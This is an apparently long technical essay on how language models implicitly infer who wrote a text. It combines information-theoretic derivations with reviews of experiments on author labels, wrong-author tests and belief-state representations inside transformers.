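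The topic may also determine the author. If only one person in a corpus writes about a certain lake, the name of the lake identifies the writer. Once that name has appeared, knowing the author adds no information about what comes next, so I(Y; A | C) is zero. A model that has learned how documents about the lake continue makes the same predictions as one that has learned how this person writes, and loss on the corpus can't distinguish the two.

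In practice, topics and authors overlap only partly. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues also compared a model that was given a paper's author with one that used only topics. Both predicted the rest of a new paper from some randomly selected words. The model given the author did better when it had few words to go on, but the topic model overtook it as the number of words grew. The topic model needed fewer words to overtake it when the topics were finer.

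Correct information about the author can't raise an ideal predictor's average loss. It did so here because the model expected each new paper to be more like its author's previous ones than it was. The researchers had also removed the most common words, which carry much of a writer's style. Their result therefore shows that the subject of a text soon becomes clear without the author's name, but not that knowing the author stops helping prediction.

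In a corpus of one-token documents, such as reviews that consist of the word "Great", there is no earlier text to infer the author from. However much the authors differ, the mixture does no better than a predictor that ignores authorship, as in the first row of the table. The same is true of the first token of any document. Real documents often begin with a title, a username or a date, and these provide evidence about the tokens that follow.

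In the last case, the author's habits change midway. Suppose a text contains ten British spellings followed by ten American ones, perhaps because a British writer has begun to quote an American report. By the halfway point, the odds that the author belongs to the British group are about 3.5 billion to 1. The odds return to even only after all ten American spellings, and the mixture's total loss is 34.7 bits. Ignoring the evidence would have given a loss of only 20 bits. Inference increases the loss here because the mixture assumes that one group wrote the whole text.

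Adding authors who switch groups to the mixture fixes this. Suppose the predictor assigns probability 1/2 to no switch and divides the other 1/2 equally among the 19 places where a switch could occur. The true history, which starts with the British group and switches after the tenth choice, has a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/19, or 1/76. A predictor that knew the group at every point would lose 3.0 bits on this text. By the same bound as before, the new mixture loses at most log₂ 76, or 6.2, bits more, for a total of at most 9.3 bits. When no switch occurs, the new mixture loses at most 2 bits more than the informed predictor, instead of 1.

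Genewein and colleagues study sources of this kind, partly because documents often change topic without an explicit marker. One method they describe averages over every possible way of dividing a sequence into segments. Another considers only some divisions and is much faster. It assumes an even chance of a switch at the halfway point, then an even chance at the middle of each half, and so on. Quotations, forum threads and articles with many editors need similar treatment.

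### Authors who are not on any list

One objection is that real authors don't form a fixed list. New people start writing every day, and a base model has to predict texts by people whose writing isn't in its training corpus.

A near match on the list is often good enough. Hutter shows that if the list lacks the true writer but contains a similar one, the limit on the extra loss rises only by the divergence between the two. Suppose a new writer chooses British spellings with probability 0.85 instead of 0.9. Treating this person as a typical member of the British group adds 0.018 bits per choice, or 0.35 over 20 choices, which raises the limit from 1 bit to 1.35. The added loss keeps growing with the length of the text, though, and would reach 18 bits after 1,000 choices.

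For longer texts, a continuous scale works better than the list. Instead of belonging to one of two groups, each writer has a personal rate of British spelling between 0 and 1, with every rate equally likely at the start. The sum in the mixture becomes an integral, and the rest of the reasoning stays the same. On a text with 18 British and 2 American spellings, this predictor loses 11.96 bits. The two-group mixture loses 10.38, and a predictor given the true rate of 0.9 would lose 9.38. Learning the rate from scratch therefore adds about 2.6 bits of loss instead of 1, but the total is still 8 bits less than without using the evidence.

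With continuous traits, this extra loss no longer has a fixed ceiling, but it grows very slowly. For d traits and a text of n tokens, Hutter finds that under certain smoothness conditions it grows as (d/2) · log₂ n, plus terms that level off. After n tokens, a predictor can usually estimate a trait only to within about 1/√n, and stating a number that precisely takes about half of log₂ n bits. Making the text four times as long therefore adds only one bit per trait.

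Learning many traits can still add a lot to the loss on a short text. For d = 100 independent traits and n = 1,000 tokens, (d/2) · log₂ n is about 500 bits, or half a bit per token. But people's traits are correlated. Someone who writes "colour" probably also writes "lorry", and a predictor that uses this correlation doesn't have to learn the two habits separately for every new writer.

A hierarchical prior captures this knowledge. It has one level for the individual writer and another for the population that writers come from. Jeon and colleagues analyse a corpus of M documents, each with T tokens. Each document has its own hidden source, and a shared variable describes how those sources vary. The average loss per token of the best predictor is then a sum of three parts:

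- the loss that remains even when the source of each document is known
- the cost of learning about the population, divided by M × T
- the cost of locating one document's source within the population, divided by T

The second part is spread across every document, so it becomes very small in a large corpus. A text by an unfamiliar author adds only the third part, which is at most log₂(N)/T bits per token for a text of T tokens and N possible sources. N can be very large without raising this limit much, because doubling it adds only one bit per document. The same reasoning explains how a model could estimate the age of someone it has never encountered. It has already learned how writing varies with age across the population, so it only has to infer from the new text where this person falls.

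The analysis assumes that documents are independent once the population is known. Forum replies break this assumption because a reply depends on the post it answers as well as on its writer.

A predictor also doesn't need to identify the exact author. Jeon and colleagues derive a second limit from an approximate description of the source. This limit is the number of bits in the description divided by the number of tokens in the document, plus the loss per token from the detail the description leaves out. Picking one writer out of a million takes 20 bits, while picking one of a thousand types takes 10. In a text of 100 tokens, that is 0.2 and 0.1 bits per token, so the type gives the better limit if ignoring individual differences adds less than 0.1 bits per token to the loss. In a text of 10,000 tokens, it is only 0.002 and 0.001, so even small individual differences are worth learning. A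 rough estimate of the kind of person writing may therefore be enough for a short comment, while estimating the individual is more useful for a book.

### Ideal predictors and trained networks

The second objection is that all of this concerns an ideal predictor, which knows the exact proportions of authors, knows how each of them writes, and has unlimited time to calculate. A trained network has none of these advantages. In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) deliberately set aside limits on computation, following Claude Shannon, who first asked what was possible and left practical methods for later. They point out that larger models trained on more data keep improving, which suggests that the processes behind real data are more complex than the models.

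The objection is correct, and it marks the limit of the derivation. For any predictor q, ideal or not, the average loss per document is

H(X | A) + I(A; X) + D(m ‖ q)

The first term is the loss of a predictor that is told who the author is, and the second is the unavoidable extra loss from having to infer the author from the text. Both depend only on the corpus. Training can reduce only the third term, the gap between the network's predictions and the mixture's. Part of this gap comes from ignoring evidence about the author, and the rest comes from the network's other errors, such as bad grammar and missing facts.

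A network benefits even if it only approximates the ideal predictor. In the spelling example, moving the posterior from 0.5 to 0.7 after one British spelling lowered the expected loss from 1 bit to 0.772, and moving it to 0.9 lowered the loss to 0.680. Training proceeds by small steps, so it is much more likely to find a method like this, where each small improvement lowers the loss, than one that helps only once it is complete.

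A network's capacity is limited, so if the capacity needed to infer the author would reduce loss more when used for grammar or facts, the best network of that size would not infer the author. Genewein and colleagues say that a trained network matches the mixture only if some setting of its weights produces the mixture's predictions and training arrives at that setting. Neither condition follows from the derivation, so experiments are needed to show whether networks come close.

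## How much knowledge of the author is worth in real text

Researchers measure the value of knowing the author by comparing two predictors on the same text, only one of which has information about the author. In one comparison, a speaker's name reduced prediction loss by between 0.04 and 0.15 bits per word, depending on what other information the model had. In another, an author's earlier writing reduced it by 0.89 bits per token, but earlier writing also contains information about topics and events.

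Most of the papers report perplexities. A fall in perplexity from P to Q saves log₂(P/Q) bits per token, so a fall from 40 to 36 saves 0.15 bits. Some papers measure perplexity per word instead of per token, which makes a modest difference because a word averages slightly more than one token.

### Labels for authors and speakers

In 2004, Rosen-Zvi and colleagues found that an author's name helps most when a model has seen little of the paper. They also tested a model that ignored topics and gave every author a separate set of word probabilities. Its predictions were clearly worse than those of the models that used topics. An author's name is useful only if the model has learned how that author writes, and the 1,557 training papers, by 2,037 authors, contained far too little text to estimate the probabilities of 13,649 words for each person.

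Jaech and Ostendorf (2017), in *Improving Context Aware Language Models*, measured how much a speaker's name helps a language model on transcripts of oral arguments at the US Supreme Court. They used small recurrent networks, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time, and about 864,000 sentences from 1990 to 2011. Each sentence was labeled with the case, the speaker and the speaker's role (justice, advocate or unidentified). They trained a separate network for each combination of labels, with the following results.

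| Labels given | Perplexity | Bits saved per word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0 |
| Role | 36.5 | 0.03 |
| Speaker | 33.6 | 0.15 |
| Speaker and role | 33.3 | 0.16 |
| Case | 31.5 | 0.24 |
| Case and role | 30.3 | 0.30 |
| Case and speaker | 29.6 | 0.33 |
| Case, speaker and role | 29.4 | 0.34 |

Jaech and Ostendorf conclude that the speaker's identity adds little useful information beyond the role. Their figures support this only when the model is also given the case. The speaker's name then saves 0.04 bits more than the role alone, compared with 0.13 bits more without the case.

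This is probably because names and cases carry much of the same information. The transcripts contain 2,276 speakers and 1,765 cases, so most advocates can have appeared in only a few. An advocate's name therefore reveals much of the subject, and the case reveals who is likely to be speaking. The justices spoke in many cases, so their names give more information about personal habits. When the researchers generated sentences from the network, Justice Breyer's tended to begin with "I mean" and Justice Kagan's with "Well".

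Film reviews gave a smaller saving. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, trained a recurrent network on 2.8 million sentences from Rotten Tomatoes. Six labels lowered its perplexity on new sentences from 24.4 to 23.3, a saving of 0.07 bits per token.

Most of these labels describe the sentence rather than its author. One gives its length, and another records whether it contains "I" or "my". The label closest to describing the author is "professional", which marks sentences by professional critics and by users the site named "super-reviewers". The 0.07 bits are the combined value of all six labels, so we can't tell from that figure how much "professional" contributed.

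### Labels for a website or community

A developer can also label a text with its source, for instance by putting the web address in front of each document during pretraining. The address of a personal blog in effect identifies the author, while that of a large forum indicates the subject, the conventions and the kind of people likely to be writing. Either way, the model starts with information it would otherwise have to infer from the text.

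Jaech and Ostendorf measured how much knowing the subreddit helps a model predict Reddit comments, using 8 million sentences. Giving the model the subreddit's name lowered perplexity from 75.2 to 66.5, a saving of 0.18 bits per word. The saving was 0.41 bits in a forum about the television show *The Flash* but only 0.04 bits in the forum called "funny", where people post about anything. This suggests that the name mostly helps by indicating the topic. A source label can therefore save more bits than a speaker's name without conveying much about any individual.

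### Earlier writing by the same person

A label helps only with authors or groups that appeared in the training data, while a person's earlier writing can help even if the model was not trained on that person's text. In *Human Language Modeling*, Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022) adapted GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to read a person's social media messages in the order they were written. The adapted model, HaRT, processes the messages in blocks of 1,024 tokens. After each block it updates a "user state", a list of numbers that summarises the person's messages so far and influences how the model processes the next block.

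The researchers trained HaRT on Facebook and Twitter messages by 96,000 people and tested it on 2,000 others. HaRT's perplexity was 26.11, compared with 48.51 for an ordinary GPT-2 that they had trained further on the same corpus, a saving of 0.89 bits per token. GPT-2's perplexity before that further training was 116.35, so learning how people write on social media in general saved 1.26 bits per token, more than the author's history saved afterwards.

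The comparison overstates the value of knowing the author, because the ordinary GPT-2 was trained on single messages. HaRT had a longer context as well as the right author's messages, and earlier messages help predict later ones partly because people return to the same subjects, repeat phrases and continue stories. A fairer control would give the ordinary model an equal amount of text by other people on the same subjects.

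A rough calculation suggests that these other benefits are large. Tweets in a later corpus by the same group average 27 tokens, so a saving of 0.89 bits per token comes to about 24 bits per tweet. Knowing the author saves an ideal predictor only as many bits as the text reveals about the author. If the whole saving came from the author's identity, an average tweet would have to reveal enough to pick out one person among about 17 million, and few tweets are that distinctive.

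Perplexity fell a lot when the researchers increased the history from two blocks to four, and less when they increased it from four to eight, or about 8,000 tokens. HaRT's advantage over GPT-2 was 0.96 bits per token for people who had other messages in the training data, and 0.82 for people who had none in the same analysis. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading the person's messages at the time of prediction.

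In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) continued training Llama 3.1 8B on texts grouped by author, adjusting only about 0.17% of its 8 billion parameters. They then scored the models on eight tasks, such as predicting a review's star rating. These scores can't be converted into bits.

In one test, the researchers left each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its activations. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false labels. On reviews of businesses, adding the author's earlier reviews lowered ordinary Llama's score from 66.0 to 63.4, but raised the score of a version trained on texts grouped by author from 66.2 to 66.8. A third version, trained on the same texts one document at a time, fell from 65.6 to 63.6, so the grouping mattered, not just the extra data.

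Standard pretraining usually treats documents as independent, so a base model gets constant practice at using the start of a document to predict the rest, but much less at using one document to predict another by the same person. Fine-tuning can easily overcome this. When the researchers fine-tuned ordinary Llama for the review task, giving it the earlier reviews raised its score from 70.9 to 74.4.

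### One text as evidence for another

Pretrained models can also use another text by the same author without further training, if the prompt makes the connection clear. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, designed a prompt that largely separates this effect from topic:

1. An instruction-tuned model rewrites two texts, A and B, in a neutral style.
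2. The prompt shows the neutral version of A, then the original A, then the neutral version of B.
3. A pretrained model gives a probability to each token of the original B.

The neutral version of B already supplies B's content, so A mainly helps by showing how A's author would phrase things. If the same person wrote both texts, A should make the original B more predictable. The score is the average log-probability of the original B's tokens, which is the negative of the loss.

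The difference between the scores with and without A shows how much reading A helped the model predict B. The benefit was much larger on the first few tokens of B and then levelled off, probably partly because B's own words soon reveal the same habits. But A also shows the model what the task is, which would help at the beginning no matter who wrote A.

To remove that general benefit, the researchers compared A with ten texts from the same kind of source. With a 24-billion-parameter model, this raised the average F1 score for deciding whether two texts had the same author from 70.3 to 74.9. The method also improved with model size when choosing among several candidate authors. On one set of English fan fiction, accuracy rose from 72% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 89% with an 8-billion-parameter one, though on a noisy set of company emails the larger model did no better.

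These results show that style carries predictive information between texts, but they don't measure how many bits it saves, because the researchers report classification scores. The researchers also don't claim that a neutral style exists. A paraphrase can keep traces of the original wording and lose some of the content, so paraphrasing separates style from topic only approximately.

### Why small savings from labels are compatible with strong inference

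The reduction in loss from labels looks small. The Supreme Court network had a loss of 5.2 bits per word without labels, and adding the speaker's name reduced this by about 3%. If knowing the author helps so little, training might seem unlikely to teach a model to infer who wrote a text.

The objection rests on confusing the value of being told the author with the value of inferring the author. A label naming the author adds only information that the text so far has not revealed. In the earlier example of 20 spelling choices, inferring whether the writer was British or American saved 9.62 bits, and being told the group at the start saved only 1 bit more. Someone who measured only the label's effect would conclude that knowing the group was worth 0.05 bits per choice, about a tenth of what inference saved.

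For an ideal predictor, the saving per word from a label must also shrink as documents get longer. A steady saving of 0.15 bits per word would pass the limit of 33 bits, enough to identify anyone alive, after 220 words. The Supreme Court figure is possible because the researchers split speeches into pieces of at most 45 words, so the network had little text to infer the speaker from.

Jaech and Ostendorf found that a network trained on tweets in nine languages could infer a tweet's language well but gained little from a language label. Although language affects which character comes next, labelling each tweet with its language lowered perplexity only from 6.44 to 6.15, or 0.07 bits per character. They suspected that the network was already inferring the language early in each tweet. They tested this by training a classifier on the final internal state of the network trained without labels,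 using just 30 tweets per language. The classifier identified the language correctly 74.6% of the time, while the most common language, Spanish, made up about a third of the network's training tweets.

Even this small saving may overstate how much the label would help an ideal predictor. Naming one of nine languages conveys at most 3.2 bits, and a saving of 0.066 bits per character adds up to that after 48 characters. If the tweets were longer than that on average, some of the improvement must have come from correcting the network's mistakes about language, or from the labelled version's extra parameters. A weak model can therefore gain more from a label than a strong one that infers the same fact more accurately.

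An author label may improve prediction only slightly because the model has already inferred the author well, because authors hardly differ, or because the model has learned too little about them to use the label. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to remove or falsify the model's estimate of the author instead of supplying a correct one.

### Models trained on a single author

The simplest way to make a model assume the wrong author is to train it on only one person's writing and then give it someone else's. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain, in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*. For each novelist, they trained a separate small GPT-2 from scratch on 643,041 tokens, leaving out one book for testing. They stopped training each model when its loss fell to 3.0 nats (about 4.3 bits)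 per token, so that all the models fitted their own authors equally well.

In all ten repetitions of the experiment, with different held-out books and samples, each author's book had the lowest loss under the model trained on that author's other books. The difference in loss between a model's own author and the others became statistically clear after one or two passes through the training data for seven of the eight authors, and after 77 passes for Twain.

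Some wrong-author models predicted a text much worse than others. The models for L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson, who both wrote Oz books, each predicted the other author's work fairly well, while the models for Austen and Thompson did so poorly. The researchers also tested the fifteenth Oz book, first published under Baum's name but now attributed by scholars to Thompson, and Thompson's model had the lower loss. Baum's and Thompson's models also each did better than the other on their own author's non-Oz book, so the shared setting can't explain the whole difference.

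To find out which words carried the information, the researchers trained new models on altered texts. Models trained only on content words, with a placeholder for each function word, reliably recognised six of the eight authors. Models trained only on function words recognised five, and those trained only on parts of speech recognised three. Both subject and style therefore contributed, while grammatical word order alone contributed much less.

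These differences don't measure how much inferring the author helps a large base model predict text. A model trained only on Austen has had no training text that mentions telephones, uses American slang or was written for children. Its loss on Thompson is high because the period, genre and subject differ as well as the author, and because it hasn't learned any English beyond what appears in Austen.

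Ficler and Goldberg found evidence that separate models are a poor substitute for one model that can change its assumption. They compared networks trained only on film-review sentences with particular labels to a single network trained on every sentence, with the labels as input. The specialised networks sometimes did better when their training sentences had to match only one or two labels and there was still plenty of text. As the number of labels grew, less text matched and the single network did better. A typical author has written far less than Dickens, so a large model has to learn most of what it knows about that author from other people's writing.

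### The wrong-author test

The wrong-author test uses a single model and changes only its assumption about who wrote the text. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues ran an early version. They took 102 new single-author papers and calculated each paper's perplexity as if each of 2,037 authors in turn had written it. With 400 topics, the true author ranked on average among the best 20. Almost every wrong author therefore gave worse predictions than the true one. A few gave better predictions, which is unsurprising because the model distinguishes authors only by their topics.

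Ficler and Goldberg did something similar with their labels. When they reversed the "professional" label and left the other five correct, perplexity rose from 23.3 to 25.0, an increase of 0.10 bits per token. This is larger than the 0.07-bit reduction from supplying all six correct labels, as expected when a network can already infer much of the information in the labels. Reversing the label for a positive or negative verdict added 0.06 bits. Reversing either of two other labels added more than 0.2 bits, but the researchers had derived those labels from the words of the sentence itself, so reversing them contradicted the sentence.

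Gwern proposes a version for current models in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. The features that stay constant across author X's texts on different topics are taken as the model's representation of X. A researcher holds these features fixed while the model predicts a text by author Y, and measures how much the loss rises.

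If the model relies heavily on its estimate of the author, the loss should rise sharply, even if a label with Y's name would have barely lowered it. If the model relies little on the estimate, the loss should hardly change. Gwern mentions 0.01 bits per character on social media as an illustration of what the test might find, not as a measurement. That would be 0.04 bits per token at about four characters per token.

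Fixing the features is stricter than stating a false name in the prompt, because it keeps the wrong assumption in place to the end of the text. A model can treat a name in the prompt as one more piece of evidence and discount it after a few sentences that don't fit. Putting a text by X before a text by Y would have the same problem, because Y's own words would soon outweigh the example.

The result is better understood as an upper estimate of how useful truesight is than as the absolute measure Gwern describes, because assuming the wrong author is worse than having no idea who is writing. In the spelling example, a predictor loses 1 bit on each choice if it ignores the evidence, 0.47 if it knows the group, and 3.00 if it is certain of the wrong group. Knowing the group would be worth 2.54 bits per choice by the wrong-author test, but inferring it can save at most 0.53.

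Choosing X at random from the whole population doesn't solve this. In the example, half of the random choices would be right, but the average loss would still be 1.74 bits, above the 1 bit from ignoring the evidence. In general, the average loss under randomly chosen authors can't be lower than the loss of a predictor that averages the same authors' probabilities first. To estimate the value of inference, a researcher would also need a condition that removes the model's estimate without replacing it, perhaps by fixing the features at their average over many authors.

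The result also depends on which authors are compared. Mistaking Thompson for Baum would hurt a model's predictions only a little, while mistaking Thompson for Austen would hurt them much more. Results for many pairs of authors, with topic and genre held as constant as possible, would be more informative than a single number.

The intervention can also raise the loss because holding features fixed may push the network into a state that never occurs with ordinary text. Holding the features of the correct author Y fixed in the same way would show how much of the increase comes from this. If the loss rises almost as much with Y's features as with X's, the test has mainly measured the disruption caused by the intervention.

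Gwern suggests then adding true statements about Y to the prompt while keeping the wrong features. The share of the lost performance that each statement restores would indicate how much that attribute matters. He expects age, sex, location and name to account for most of the benefit, with tens of thousands of subtler attributes making up the rest. The order of the statements would affect these shares, because a well-known author's name already implies their age, sex and location.

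## Whether training produces a representation of the author

Training can produce a network that infers the author, at least when the corpus is simple. In small artificial corpora, researchers know the hidden source of every document, and networks have learned to estimate it without seeing a label. In some of these experiments, changing the estimate inside the network also changed its output as the theory predicts. There is less evidence from ordinary text, because a network also uses its capacity for many other regularities and nobody can calculate an ideal predictor's estimate.

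### Andreas's artificial encyclopedia

Andreas tested the simplest version of the problem with his artificial encyclopedia. He calls authors A-type if they believe only the first set of propositions, B-type if they believe only the second, and O-type if they believe both. He generated 10,000 documents, each a list of ten propositions by a single author. The documents had markers for their start and end, but no label identifying the author's type. He then trained a network on them by next-token prediction. The network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, here 512 of them, called the hidden state.

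Andreas then trained a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, to predict the author's type from the hidden state at the fifth token. It was right for 98% of new documents, compared with about 33% for guessing. This is roughly the highest accuracy possible from five tokens. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one proposition, an O-type author's first five propositions all come from the same set in one case out of 16. A reader then can't tell this author from an A-type or B-type one, so the highest possible accuracy is about 97.9%.

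When Andreas had the network generate documents, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the other 36% only with an O-type author. A network that ignored the author would keep drawing from both sets, so only about one in 500 of its documents would stay within a single set.

He also changed the hidden state directly by averaging the states that the network produced on A-type articles and starting new documents from this average. The network then generated A-type propositions 89% of the time, and the remaining samples were O-type. The lack of B-type samples makes sense, because A-type propositions rule out a B-type author but never rule out an O-type one.

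Discovering the author is much harder in real text. Under the same assumptions, knowing the author of an encyclopedia article saves two-thirds of a bit per proposition on average, whereas knowing the speaker's name saved at most 0.15 bits per word in the Supreme Court transcripts. The encyclopedia also has no grammar, topics or facts for the network to learn instead. The experiment shows that a network can discover an unlabelled author through training when authorship is the main regularity in the corpus.

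Andreas warns that training often fails to find hidden variables. Programs that infer grammar from unlabelled sentences often settle on the wrong structure, and a few dozen labelled examples improve them greatly. He suggests that labelling a few documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help language models in the same way. Real corpora already contain some labels of this kind, such as bylines, usernames and biographical notes.

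### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a network that learned from real text to track whether product reviewers were pleased. It was an LSTM with 4,096 units, trained on more than 82 million Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014, without the star ratings.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from the values of the network's units whether film reviews on another site, IMDB, were positive or negative. One unit contained almost all the relevant information. A cutoff on its value classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

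This unit also affected the text the network generated. The network produced positive reviews when the researchers fixed the unit at 1 and negative reviews when they fixed it at −1, though the negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the corpus, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

Sentiment is a temporary state of the author and doesn't identify them. The unit's value changes during a review, and the researchers describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment. A customer may love a hammock and hate a phone charger, so the unit can't reveal that the same person wrote both reviews. The network also seemed to rely mainly on the last few sentences of longer documents. That is enough to track a mood, but a network that loses the beginning of a text can't accumulate weak evidence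 about the author's lasting traits.

Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the network represented sentiment so cleanly. They think sentiment probably helps a great deal in predicting a review, which is the third step of the general argument. The network would then represent sentiment because doing so lowers the loss. They also suggest that the arithmetic inside an LSTM may make it more likely to store a property in a single unit, which would explain why the network represents sentiment in one place.

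### Inferring the source of a document

Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, as inference about a document's hidden concept. Their proofs assume a network that fits the training distribution exactly, so they also tested real networks on an artificial corpus called GINC. The corpus had 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens, and one of five concepts generated each document.

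After training, each network received prompts with up to 64 short examples from one concept and had to complete another example. Its accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training corpus had only one concept or contained every possible sequence of two tokens in random order. The networks therefore learned to infer the source only when doing so had helped during training.

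Networks trained on five concepts also failed on prompts from concepts that were not in the corpus. This is a concern for the argument about authors, since a base model constantly reads text by people it has never encountered. But five concepts give a network little chance to learn how concepts vary, whereas a corpus with millions of writers contains much more evidence about how people differ.

Two networks with nearly the same loss can differ in how well they infer the source. In one version of the test, a 16-layer transformer (the design behind most current language models) had a loss of 1.33 on new documents and completed 84.7% of the prompts correctly. An LSTM had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but completed 95.8% correctly. The prompts joined unrelated examples in a way the training documents did not, so predicting ordinary documents well didn't guarantee completing the prompts correctly.

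Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that any network that predicts a mixed corpus well must adapt to the source of each text, whatever its architecture. They describe a hierarchy in which a model gradually infers the language, genre, author and attitude of a text. Their experiments used much simpler data. In one, each sequence was mostly filler words, with occasional mentions of either "Mr. Wonka" or "Mr. Dursley" but never both. The trained network's predictions were uncertain for the first name in a sequence and confident for later ones.

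This result supports only the weak version of the conclusion, that a model predicts as if it had inferred the source. The losses changed abruptly during training, as usually happens when induction heads form. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. An induction head can predict "Wonka" after "Mr." without any representation of which book the text resembles.

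In another of their experiments, each sequence recorded the tosses of one coin from a collection with different biases. Copying isn't enough to predict these tosses well. A network has to estimate the coin's bias from the number of heads so far, just as it would estimate a writer's personal rate of British spelling. For a fair coin, the theory predicts that the loss should rise at first, because a single head makes a biased coin seem more likely. With a very large collection of evenly spaced biases, the expected loss is 1 bit on the first toss and 1.085 bits on the second. Averaged over all the coins, the extra loss from not knowing the bias should eventually halve whenever the number of tosses doubles. The trained transformers closely followed both predictions.

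### Belief states in a network's activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked inside the network for a representation of the inferred source. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a machine with several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows how the machine works but sees only its tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state.

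If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then the belief state after token x is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where T(x) is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones. The bottom of the fraction is the total probability of x, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the hidden state never changes, this becomes the rule for updating the weights of possible authors.

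One of their machines, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the machine is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the beliefs someone can form from Mess3's tokens make up a fractal. The transformer trained on Mess3 carried 64 numbers at each position from layer to layer, called the residual stream. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to convert these numbers into points in the triangle, and the points formed the same fractal.

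The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. It disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, so the regression had not imposed the shape on the data.

A second machine, RRXOR, tests whether the network keeps information that doesn't affect the next token. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The pattern was spread across the layers, with no single layer containing all of it.

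Keeping these differences helps because they can affect later tokens, just as a writer's politics may start to matter only when the subject changes.

Shai and colleagues suggest that a language model treats its users as separate sources and has to identify both the user and the user's current state. They did not test this on people. They found belief states in the network but did not establish how it calculates them. A follow-up paper, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), proposes that attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, performs a constrained form of the belief update.

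All the machines in the 2024 experiments had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. An exact belief state for natural language would need more numbers than a transformer's residual stream contains, so if large language models hold something similar, it must be compressed.

### Several traits at once

A model could compress its estimate of an author by tracking each trait separately. Ten traits with three possible values each have 59,049 combinations, and a full belief state assigns a probability to every one. Tracking the traits separately takes only 20 numbers, two per trait, because each trait's three probabilities sum to 1.

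Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of these forms networks learn. They ran five independent hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token at each step, so nothing in the data revealed that there were five. A full belief state would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate belief states would vary in 10 in total. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for nearly all the variation in the activations fell to about 10. A larger network, large enough to represent the full belief state, gave similar results.

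Separate beliefs lose information when the traits are connected. Suppose a slang word is common among teenagers everywhere and among Australians of all ages. If the writer is Australian, the word is weaker evidence of youth, but a model that keeps age and nationality separate misses this connection. When the researchers added dependencies between the hidden processes, the networks still learned separate beliefs early in training, and expanded this representation only gradually as the loss kept falling. If language models learn about authors in the same way, they should acquire rough estimates of separate traits before they learn how the traits interact.

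*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studied two hidden processes that respond to each other's output, as people do in a conversation. A transformer trained on the combined sequence learned a separate belief state for each process. Linear probes recovered both with an R² of at least 0.992. Participants in a real forum thread are far more complicated than these processes and may come and go.

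### Evidence against exact Bayesian inference

An ideal predictor doesn't learn anything, on average, from text that it generates itself. Suppose it has read context c, draws the next token y from its own probabilities m(y | c), and then updates its posterior. The average new weight of author a is

Σ m(y | c) · π(a | c) · p(y | c, a) / m(y | c) = π(a | c)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The two m(y | c) terms cancel, and the probabilities p(y | c, a) add up to one, so the weight stays the same on average. In the spelling example, the posterior for the British group after one British spelling is 0.9. The next choice is British with probability 0.82, which raises the posterior to 0.988, and American with probability 0.18, which lowers it to 0.5. The average is still 0.9. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

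Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a related property to test Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models artificial data in which order carries no information, like patients' results in a drug trial. After seeing 50 results, a Bayesian predictor's forecast for the 51st should equal its average forecast for the 100th, even if it has generated the results in between. The models passed this test over short runs of generated data, but their predictions drifted over longer runs. Their uncertainty also didn't change with more data the way a Bayesian system's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

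Xie and colleagues found another departure in their own experiments, where reordering the same four examples changed a network's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that trained networks don't calculate an exact posterior. They are weaker evidence against author inference, because a predictor can lower its loss even if it uses only some of the evidence about the author or weights it imperfectly. The tests also used lists of outcomes whose order doesn't matter, unlike the order of words in a text, and all four language models are old. Still, if the drift shifts a model's estimate of the author as it reads its own output, a long generated text may gradually take on a different implied author even though the model has received no new information.

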